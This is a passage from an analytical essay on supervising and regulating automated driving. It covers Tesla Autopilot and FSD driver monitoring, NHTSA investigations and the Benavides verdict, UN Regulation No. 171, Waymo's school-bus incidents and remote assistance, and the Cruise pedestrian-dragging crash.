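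Steering-wheel torque is easy to measure but a poor guide to attention. The sensor can detect the hand of a driver who is reading a message and may miss the light touch of one who is watching the road. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and triggered 3,858 warnings in a little over 12,000 miles. The driver had at least one hand on the wheel for roughly half of the warnings. Drivers learned the pattern of the warnings and let them escalate less often, but they could do this by nudging the wheel at the right time without paying more attention.

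The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated Autopilot from 2021 to 2024. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. NHTSA excluded 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or relevant to the crash, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the remaining crashes, which killed 14 people, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path.

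For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time for which the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

More than half the drivers had at least five seconds to react, longer than the Tempe operator would have had. In 135 incidents with usable data on how the driver responded, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement. The monitoring passed verification because it worked as Tesla had specified, but it failed validation because most drivers still braked too late or not at all.

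NHTSA selected crashes, so its data exclude drivers who braked in time and don't show how often Autopilot users miss a hazard. The figures do show what happened when supervision failed, and the hazards were visible for long enough that it is hard to argue they appeared too suddenly for drivers to react.

The design of Autopilot may have contributed in other ways. NHTSA compared it with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on driver engagement with a system that owners could use in many places. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. This can discourage drivers from taking part and can also confuse them. In 55 crashes in the detailed analysis, the driver appeared to have switched off Autosteer unintentionally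 while the cruise control stayed on, and 43 of these crashes followed within five seconds. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

### The 2023 recall

Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023, covering every model with Autopilot, and changed the software remotely. In its filing, which NHTSA quotes, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy had five parts:

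1. An optional setting starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, a driver who overrides the steering also switches off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably.
2. The car checks attention more strictly when it approaches traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways.
3. It monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot starts.
4. Drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings lose access to Autopilot for a week.
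5. Warnings on the Model 3 and Model Y are larger and closer to the driver's line of sight.

Four months later NHTSA began checking whether this had worked. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that had the new software, including nine frontal collisions. When testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the old and new software began giving warnings. The one-pull setting was off by default on recalled cars, and drivers could change it while driving.

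The 20 crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate the problem, but not whether the remedy reduced it. To find out, NHTSA needed to know how far cars had driven on Autopilot with and without the new software, so it asked Tesla for weekly figures.

By July 2025, Tesla had updated 2,002,587 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, or 98.6%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). This is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road, which is much harder to establish.

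### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, partly because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

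In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company alone. Marketing was part of the case. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge's pretrial opinion mentions a 2016 Tesla video. The footage, which later turned out to be staged, carried a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

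The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the appeal was pending in the summer. Supporters of the company filed several arguments in July:

- Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) maintains that the punitive award has no legal basis, since the jury considered the driver primarily responsible.
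- The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counts only Tesla's share, the limit would be about $129 million.
- The US Chamber of Commerce, in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), objects to making companies liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry.

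The Chamber's concern is reasonable, because a jury reviewing one crash can always think of a feature that would have prevented it. NHTSA's comparison weakens the argument in this case, since other companies combined their systems with stronger engagement checks, although NHTSA made the comparison some years after the crash. The trade publication Electrek defends the punitive award, arguing that it makes a company pay for overselling its system.

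The 33% is the share of responsibility that one jury assigned for one crash, and another jury could assign a different share. Whatever the appeal court decides, an engineer cannot use that figure to determine how good driver monitoring has to be.

### Supervised Full Self-Driving in late 2026

Full Self-Driving (Supervised) does much more than Autopilot, including turning at junctions, responding to traffic lights and following a route through a city, but it is still a driver-assistance system. In 2024 Tesla began to rely mainly on the cabin camera to monitor drivers using it and dropped most of the prompts to hold the wheel. If drivers become more complacent as failures become rarer, this more capable system needs better monitoring than Autopilot did.

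NHTSA is investigating it on several grounds. In October 2025 the agency opened an inquiry into about 2.88 million cars after reports that the system had run red lights and entered lanes for oncoming traffic, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). In March 2026 it escalated another inquiry, which covers 3.2 million cars and concerns poor visibility. Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters explain that NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall. NHTSA lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. It is concerned that glare or dust can impair the cameras without the system detecting the problem or alerting the driver until immediately before a crash. A driver who sees the road clearly through sun glare has no reason to suspect that the car doesn't, and so can't compensate for it.

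More fatal crashes came to light in the autumn. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, and the Dutch file on the system is sealed. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more from federal records, again with redactions. A system can be engaged without having caused the crash, and without the redacted passages, outsiders cannot tell whether the system failed, the driver intervened wrongly or someone else was at fault.

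A Tesla in Texas hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) identifies the system as Full Self-Driving, not Autopilot. Police have charged the driver with manslaughter. The override rule that Lütge and colleagues proposed for Levels up to 3 protects people when the driver is right and the system is wrong, but it would endanger them in a case like this.

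### UN Regulation No. 171

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, turns the driver's duty to supervise into requirements on the car. It covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed together, and it applies in the European Union but not in the United States. (The separate UN regulation on automated driving systems has its own test of whether a user is "suitably engaged".)

The system must monitor whether drivers are holding the wheel and where they are looking. If a driver looks away from the road, the system must give a first alert within five seconds. The alerts then become more insistent, and if the driver still doesn't respond, the system tells them to take control. If that fails too, it must bring the car to a controlled stop. Drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention lose access to the system until they restart the car. Manufacturers must not describe the system in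 ways that exaggerate what it can do, which addresses NHTSA's complaint about the name "Autopilot". They must also monitor the system in use and report to the authorities.

The five-second limit makes this a testable requirement. The regulation would not have applied to Uber's prototype, but the Tempe recordings show where such a limit would help and where it would not. The operator's 26.5-second look at her phone, more than 20 minutes before the crash, would have triggered a series of alerts, which might have led her to stop watching the television show. But her last look lasted only about five seconds, so an alert would have sounded just as she looked up. In the final three minutes she looked down 23 times, and only seven of these looks lasted three seconds or more. A driver can therefore spend a third of a journey looking at a phone while rarely exceeding five seconds at a time.

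A limit on the total time spent looking away, for instance in any one minute, would catch this pattern. It still would not help drivers who watch an obstacle and expect the car to brake. To cover them, a regulator could test the driver and the system together, as in this invented example:

> The test uses 59 drivers who resemble the car's buyers. After an hour of faultless assisted driving on a test track, each driver's car approaches a stationary vehicle that has been visible for six seconds, and the assistance system does not react. The drivers do not know this will happen. The system passes only if none of them hits the vehicle.

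As in the earlier examples, 59 successes in a row would be good evidence that at least 95% of drivers can cope. If 28% of drivers failed, as in the experiment by Victor and colleagues, the chance of all 59 passing would be less than one in a hundred million. Adding more warnings to pay attention would probably not be enough for the system to pass the test. The manufacturer might have to keep drivers more involved in steering, or leave an independent emergency-braking system switched on.

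### Meaningful human control

In *Ethics and Self-driving Cars* (2016), a white paper for the Dutch road authority, the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio proposes a different standard for judging supervision, "meaningful human control", an idea borrowed from the debate about autonomous weapons. He wants designers to preserve such control to prevent new risks to life and "responsibility gaps", in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Control can be meaningful without being direct, so a driver doesn't need a hand on the wheel to have it, and a hand on the wheel doesn't guarantee it.

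In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

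Uber's car failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved presumably agreed that a car should slow down for a person in the road, but the software did not connect that reason with what its sensors detected. It did respond to the engineers' wish to avoid needless hard braking, which is also a human reason. A system can therefore track one person's reasons and ignore more important ones, so a tester needs a ranking of reasons, much like the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues, to judge clearly whether the system meets the condition.

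Tracing gives a mixed result for Tempe. The operator understood the system and knew she was supposed to intervene, so she seems to satisfy the condition. But it would be odd to say that she had meaningful control while watching television, or that Uber could rely on a kind of attention that people are known to be bad at sustaining. Managers were better placed to control the risk, yet Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the danger of testing on public roads.

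The weak point with Autopilot is the driver's understanding of it. NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. In 2019 Autopilot did not stop for red lights or stop signs, so it did not respond to what mattered most as the car approached the Key Largo intersection. If McGee was also pressing the accelerator while he reached for his phone, the car responded to the pedal but not to his reasons, since he surely did not want to drive into a parked car. Tesla's engineers did understand these limits. On this view they are partly responsible for giving the system to people who did not, which is close to what the jury decided.

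Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set no thresholds, but parts of their account can be tested. A company could stage hazards and check that the car responds to them. It could also ask owners, after a month of use, what the car will do at a stop sign or in low sun, and require 95% of them to answer correctly. Drivers can know the answer and still not be ready to act on it, as the 21 drivers on the test track showed. But a company can hardly claim that its customers control the car if it doesn't know what they believe about it.

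### Whether supervised systems prevent crashes overall

Supporters of driver assistance can accept all of this and reply that drivers are also inattentive without it. A crash with a supervised system requires both the system and the driver to fail, so the two together could be safer than a driver alone, even if the driver pays less attention. Tesla says Full Self-Driving is ten times safer than humans, and US senators asked for proof in June 2026 (Carscoops, *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, 2026).

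The reply is sound in principle. Let d be the share of hazards that a person misses when driving without assistance, s the share that the system misses, and c the share of the system's misses that the supervising driver also misses. Assistance prevents crashes if

> s × c < d

Suppose an unassisted driver misses one hazard in 10,000, the system misses one in 1,000, and supervisors fail to catch 28% of the system's misses. Assisted cars then miss 2.8 hazards in 10,000, almost three times as many as the unassisted driver. If the system improves to miss only one hazard in 10,000, assisted cars miss 0.28 in 10,000, less than a third as many as the unassisted driver. A better system can therefore make up for a complacent driver. The dangerous period is when the system is good enough to be trusted but still misses many more hazards than a person.

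These invented figures can't show which side of the line a real system is on, and the usual crash statistics are misleading in at least two ways. First, they include different types of crash. Tesla automatically learns mainly about crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Comparing airbag crashes in one group of cars with all police-reported crashes in another would make the first group look 5.6 times safer, even if both were equally safe.

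The other problem is that drivers may use the system more on safer roads. Suppose that cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in cities, with or without assistance. If 90% of assisted miles but only 40% of unassisted miles are on motorways, assisted driving has 1.3 crashes per million miles and unassisted driving has 2.8. Combined with the first error, this would make a system with no effect on safety look about 12 times safer. A ratio of ten therefore proves little without the data behind it, although this example doesn't show that Tesla's figure contains either error.

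Independent evidence is not encouraging so far. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied BMW and Nissan cars and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Those systems were much simpler than today's Full Self-Driving, so the result may not apply to it. Automatic emergency braking has a better record. It leaves the driving to a person and acts only when that person fails, which avoids complacency almost entirely.

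A fair comparison would count every crash, not only those in which airbags deployed, and would include crashes shortly after the driver or the system switched the assistance off. NHTSA's 2024 request to Tesla counts a crash if Autopilot was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it began. The comparison would also need miles driven with and without the system on the same types of road, in similar weather and by similar drivers. Even then, people who choose to use the system may differ from those who don't.

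The most convincing evidence would come from a randomised trial. For a year, a carmaker could give supervised driving to a random half of the buyers who want it and only emergency braking to the other half. An independent body could then compare all insurance claims from the two groups. Tesla already switches features on and off remotely and offers free trials of Full Self-Driving, so it could run such a study more easily than almost any other company.

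## Remote assistance: Waymo and the school buses of Austin

Waymo's robotaxis have nobody in the driver's seat, but their software can request help from a person elsewhere. On 12 January 2026 one of them stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a question about the bus to a remote assistance agent. The agent gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past while children were boarding.

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. This leaves little to interpret, so it is much easier to write as a rule for a computer than "keep a safe distance", but the rule only helps if the car recognises the signals.

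### The recall of December 2025

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Most of the reports that followed came from Austin. In a letter quoted by The Robot Report, the city's school district counted 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

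Austin found so many incidents partly because its school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm. The safety researcher Phil Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports from Atlanta depended on somebody happening to see the car.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software release that reached most of its cars in mid-September. The cars were designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus. The car then moved off to get out of the way. The remedy prioritizes staying still for the bus over clearing its path.

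Waymo installed this fix between 5 and 17 November. When it filed the recall on 10 December, all 3,067 vehicles already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions related to the fault.

The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the cars obeyed the law, but Waymo refused. The district reported that Waymo cars passed stopped school buses five times in November after Waymo had issued an update, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026). Some of these incidents may have happened before the update reached every car. Koopman asks what evidence should make a company suspend its service, and suggests adapting the penalty points that human drivers receive. Waymo also had less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using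 bus-tracking software to avoid the buses.

### One wrong answer

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the January event. The bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of a street with no central divider, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The empty Waymo, approaching from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

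The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past in the lane next to the Waymo. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

This was not the fault that led to the recall. In the autumn, cars moved off because the software wrongly calculated that they were in the way, whereas in January the car moved off after a person gave it false information. Even a perfect November fix would not have stopped the car from passing the bus. A requirement that the car stay stopped for every active school bus would count both the autumn and January events as failures, but a test for the recalled fault would cover only the autumn ones.

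The NTSB's account shows that the car accepted a remote agent's wrong answer to a simple factual question. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the error. The agent may have had a poor view, although it was daylight and the weather was clear, or may have misread the question or pressed the wrong button. The account does not support two popular explanations. The agent was not overseas, and nobody has shown that a slow connection caused the error. A delay of a fraction of a second is an unlikely cause because the car was standing still, other vehicles went by while it waited, and the stop arms were still out when it drove on.

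### Two open investigations

The NTSB is also examining a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route. It later added a 25 March incident, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026). The agency will issue recommendations, but it can't force anyone to follow them. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

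NHTSA can seek another recall. On 6 November 2026 it closed its original evaluation and opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

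The fact that most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the software fix does not show that the fix had no effect. Only eight weeks passed between the first known case of the recalled fault and the end of the installation, and NHTSA's evaluation stayed open for almost a year after that. A fair comparison needs the number of incidents per school bus encountered, before and after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

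Waymo replies that it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the police can only cite a car if a camera or a witness catches the violation. Waymo found the first known case of the recalled fault through its own monitoring, and that case never led to a citation.

### How remote assistance works

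Waymo (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. The software keeps processing sensor data while it waits for an answer, and Waymo reports that the software resolves the vast majority of such situations without help.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that agents do not continuously watch any car. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Working without pause, they would supply about 706,000 minutes a week. Waymo's cars were giving over 400,000 rides a week, so agents could spend less than two minutes on the average ride. That is too little time to drive the cars remotely, but enough to answer many yes-or-no questions, which may take only a few seconds each.

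Tesla told Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff can also drive a vehicle, at up to 10 mph. Waymo's ordinary agents cannot, although its US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. A remote driver needs a fast, steady connection because the scene changes as the car moves, while an assistant answering a question about a stationary car mainly needs a clear picture and enough time.

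BSI (2023), from Britain's standards body, excludes driving and "any immediate safety critical interventions" from its definition of remote assistance. That boundary is hard to apply in Austin because the agent only supplied information, but that information determined whether a car drove past children getting on a bus.

### Senator Markey's survey

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the results in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles receive remote assistance.

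In its letter to the senator, May Mobility argued against publishing its rate because the rate changes quickly as its technology improves, and because figures from different companies are not comparable without a standard definition. This is a poor argument for publishing nothing, though a good one for creating a standard definition.

*Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026) reports that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo was the only company with agents abroad. It requires those agents to hold a local driver's licence, but not an American one. This is a reasonable concern, because traffic rules differ between countries and an agent may never have seen an American school bus in use. It does not explain the January error, however, because an agent in Michigan made it.

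The survey also asked about delays.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not published | Not published |

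Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. At 50 km/h a car travels about four metres in 300 milliseconds. That delay covers only the connection, and the agent also has to notice the request, understand the scene and answer, which probably takes several seconds. Markey had asked how long a vehicle waits before a person starts to respond, which is a better measure of how quickly help arrives.

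Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends remote assistance, considers it neither new nor especially interesting. That is a fair view of the fact that it exists, but information is missing on how often cars use it and how often the answers they receive are wrong.

### Whether the car can reject bad advice

Waymo's main defence is that its agents give advice, which the driving system can use or reject. The other companies told Markey much the same. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

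This protection works well for some kinds of advice, such as a suggested path around roadworks. If a pedestrian steps into the path, the car can detect them and stop. The protection works badly when the agent supplies a fact that the software could not establish itself, because software that could reliably identify "No" as the wrong answer would not have needed to send the question. The car can still reject an answer that later images contradict, but in Austin it evidently did not.

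In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that an assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is performing part of the driving task. Waymo had described such information as just one additional input, and Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. He suggests that a Waymo may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it receives help.

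That suggestion doesn't fit SAE International's definitions well, because a Level 2 driver has to watch the road the whole time, while an agent answers a single question. But his practical conclusion doesn't depend on the label. He wants to know whether the robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe together, which requires testing both.

Waymo (2025) reports that it had its remote assistance programme independently audited. An audit can confirm that a company trains and supervises its agents properly, but the public still has no figure for how often they answer correctly.

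### Why a human check adds less than it seems

People are very good at recognising school buses, but remote agents may correct fewer of a car's mistakes than that skill suggests. They see only the cases that were difficult for the software, and many of these are difficult for people too. Low sun, for example, can hide a flashing light from both the software and the agent. When Xie and colleagues degraded street images with fog and blur, people's answers also got worse.

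In an invented example, a fleet meets 10,000 school buses with active signals. The software is confident about 9,900 of them but wrong about 20 of those, and the cars drive past these 20 without requesting help. It is unsure about the other 100 and would get 30 of them wrong if it had to rely on its best guess.

| What the car does when unsure | Buses passed illegally |
|---|---|
| Follows its own best guess | 20 + 30 = 50 |
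| Asks agents who are right 99.9% of the time, as they are for ordinary buses | 20 + 0.1 = about 20 |
| Asks agents who are right 90% of the time, because these cases are hard | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| Stays stopped | 20 + 0 = 20 |

A company that tested its agents on ordinary buses would expect them to make one mistake in 1,000 answers, but they would make one in ten. They would still prevent 20 of the 50 violations, but they could do nothing about the 20 buses that the software got wrong with high confidence.

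In this example, waiting works better than asking a remote assistant. It also adds no unnecessary delay, because a car has to wait for a school bus with its signals on anyway. When the signals are off, a car that always waited would block the road for no reason. Remote assistance is most valuable in these cases and in scenes like the empty bag in the road, which are hard for software to interpret but easy for a person.

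The January scene may have been one of the easy ones. If so, the agent's mistake is more worrying, because it shows that agents can be wrong even when the view is good.

### When many cars need help at once

Waiting for an answer has its own risks. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait until somebody answers.

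Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that, as a result, requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm and answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service just before 6 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, although Waymo notes that ordinary traffic caused some of these. The cars eventually drove on by themselves in over 96% of cases.

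One agent for 43 cars is enough when requests arrive at different times. A power cut, flood or large public event can make hundreds of cars send the same request within minutes. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to notify its cars of a local power cut so that they send fewer requests. This reduces the queue, but the software makes more of these decisions without a human check.

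### Requirements for a remote answer

A requirement that "a human shall be available to assist" would not have prevented the January error, because a human was available and did assist. The following examples are more precise, though their thresholds are invented.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Agents receive recorded scenes mixed in with their normal requests. In 299 scenes with active school bus signals, they never answer that the signals are off. |
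| Wording | The software asks separately whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether its red lights are flashing and whether a stop arm is out. Agents can always answer "I can't tell". |
| Limits | After a "No", the car stays stopped unless the remaining probability of active signals is below 5%. |
| Second check | Where the law protects people with a special rule, two agents must agree independently before the car proceeds. |
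| Disclosure | Every three months the company publishes requests per 1,000 miles, the share of answers that changed the car's plan and the share that an audit found to be wrong. |

As in earlier examples, 299 correct answers in a row would be good evidence of at least 99% accuracy. The test scenes should come from real requests, since a random selection of buses would be too easy. The correct answers should come from another source, such as the bus's own cameras, because a second agent checking the same blurred video could make the same mistake.

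The wording matters because "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions. An agent who mistakes the school bus for an ordinary bus and one who recognizes it but overlooks its lights would both answer "No". Penquitt and colleagues got clearer labels from annotators by splitting a similar question. Agents should also know how the car will use their answer, since someone who knows that "No" will send it past the bus may look again.

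To limit what an agent's answer can override, a developer has to work out how much the answer should change the software's estimate. Suppose the software gives a 50% probability that the signals are active, and agents are right 90% of the time in such cases. In 100 scenes, 50 have active signals, and agents wrongly answer "No" in five of them. They correctly answer "No" in 45 of the other 50. Five of the 50 "No" answers are therefore wrong, so after a "No" the probability that the signals are active is still 10%, and the car should stay where it is.

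If a second agent also answers "No", the probability falls to about 1.2% (0.5 out of 41) and the car can go. That calculation assumes the two agents make mistakes independently. Showing the second agent newer images or a different camera view would help make their mistakes more independent.

Requiring two agents for every request would double the work, so it makes sense only for a short list of situations. Recent events suggest candidates besides school buses. The NTSB is looking into Waymos that drove past lowered railway barriers, and *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports a November recall over places where people direct traffic by hand.

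Nobody outside the company can judge the scale of the problem without disclosure, although disclosure would not have stopped the car in January. If agents answered 1% of requests wrongly for a fleet that drives four million miles a week, they would make 400 mistakes a week at one request every 100 miles, but only four at one request every 10,000 miles.

Some of the necessary records already exist. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that Aurora records every session under the agent's user ID and investigates errors. Its agents work 12-hour shifts with breaks, so these records could show whether they make more mistakes towards the end of a shift. Uber later limited its test drivers to four hours, although watching a road continuously is probably more tiring than answering occasional questions.

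### Proposed rules and four kinds of remote support

When he published the survey, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and announced that he was working on a bill. The bill would set standards for where agents work, their qualifications and the delay between them and the vehicle, and it would require companies to report on their operations (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The reporting rules look the most useful, because an agent in Michigan with an American licence and a fast connection would meet the other standards and could still wrongly answer "No". A limit on wrong answers would address the January error more directly.

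NHTSA may include a chapter on remote assistance in its new guidance on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance will be voluntary, and the public can comment on the proposed topics until July 2027.

International rules have an even more basic problem with terminology. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* records that the draft UN regulation on automated driving used the word "remote" 19 times but defined only "remote termination". The draft also used both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", and a proposed note in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the drafters intended no difference in meaning. Both terms refer to cases where the automated system needs support with a decision but still performs the whole driving task. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters also agreed to give no guidance on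 how to report that a vehicle needed such help, so companies could count these events differently.

In October 2026 Britain presented a paper to the UN working group that sorts the terms into four categories.

| Category | What the remote person or system does |
|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables automated driving until somebody lifts the restriction |
| Remote fleet management | Observes vehicles without driving them |
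| Remote assistance | Provides information while the automated system keeps driving |
| Remote driving | Performs the driving task from outside the vehicle |

The agent in Novi belongs under remote assistance. Koopman would probably object that this category lets a company treat someone who supplies a crucial fact as a mere adviser. The categories are still useful because a regulator could set separate rules, with a strict limit on delay for remote driving and a strict limit on wrong answers for remote assistance.

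Britain proposes to agree on the categories and definitions first and add them to the regulation without new requirements. New requirements might follow, including one for how a vehicle must behave when the remote support it expects does not arrive. The San Francisco power cut would be a good test case for it. The paper so far proposes only "further consideration" of remote answers that arrive on time but are wrong.

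## Reporting and recording after a crash: the Cruise case

After a robotaxi crash, the police have no driver to question, and most of the evidence is in the company's own data. Accountability therefore requires the car to record what happened, the company to report it truthfully and the law to specify who is responsible. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors (GM), had a detailed recording after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. It lost its permits largely because of what it left out of its account to regulators.

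### Seventeen seconds in San Francisco

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a woman then began to cross there against the signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

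| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the Cruise car is doing 5.5 mph and speeding up |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane; it is doing 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic forces her to stop in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead of it |
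| −0.25 | The Cruise software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph; the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) |

The Nissan's driver caused the first collision and fled, but the Cruise car still had chances to do better. It more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned component predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. That prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide.

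Engineering consultants hired for the inquiry found that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It was travelling at about 8.2 m/s and, with braking of 8 m/s², would have needed 4.2 metres to stop. That left just over a quarter of a second to react, but the software took about half a second to send the braking command.

The dragging was a separate failure. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software made the car either stay put or pull over after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. At close range, the car's body hid much of the woman from its lidar, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

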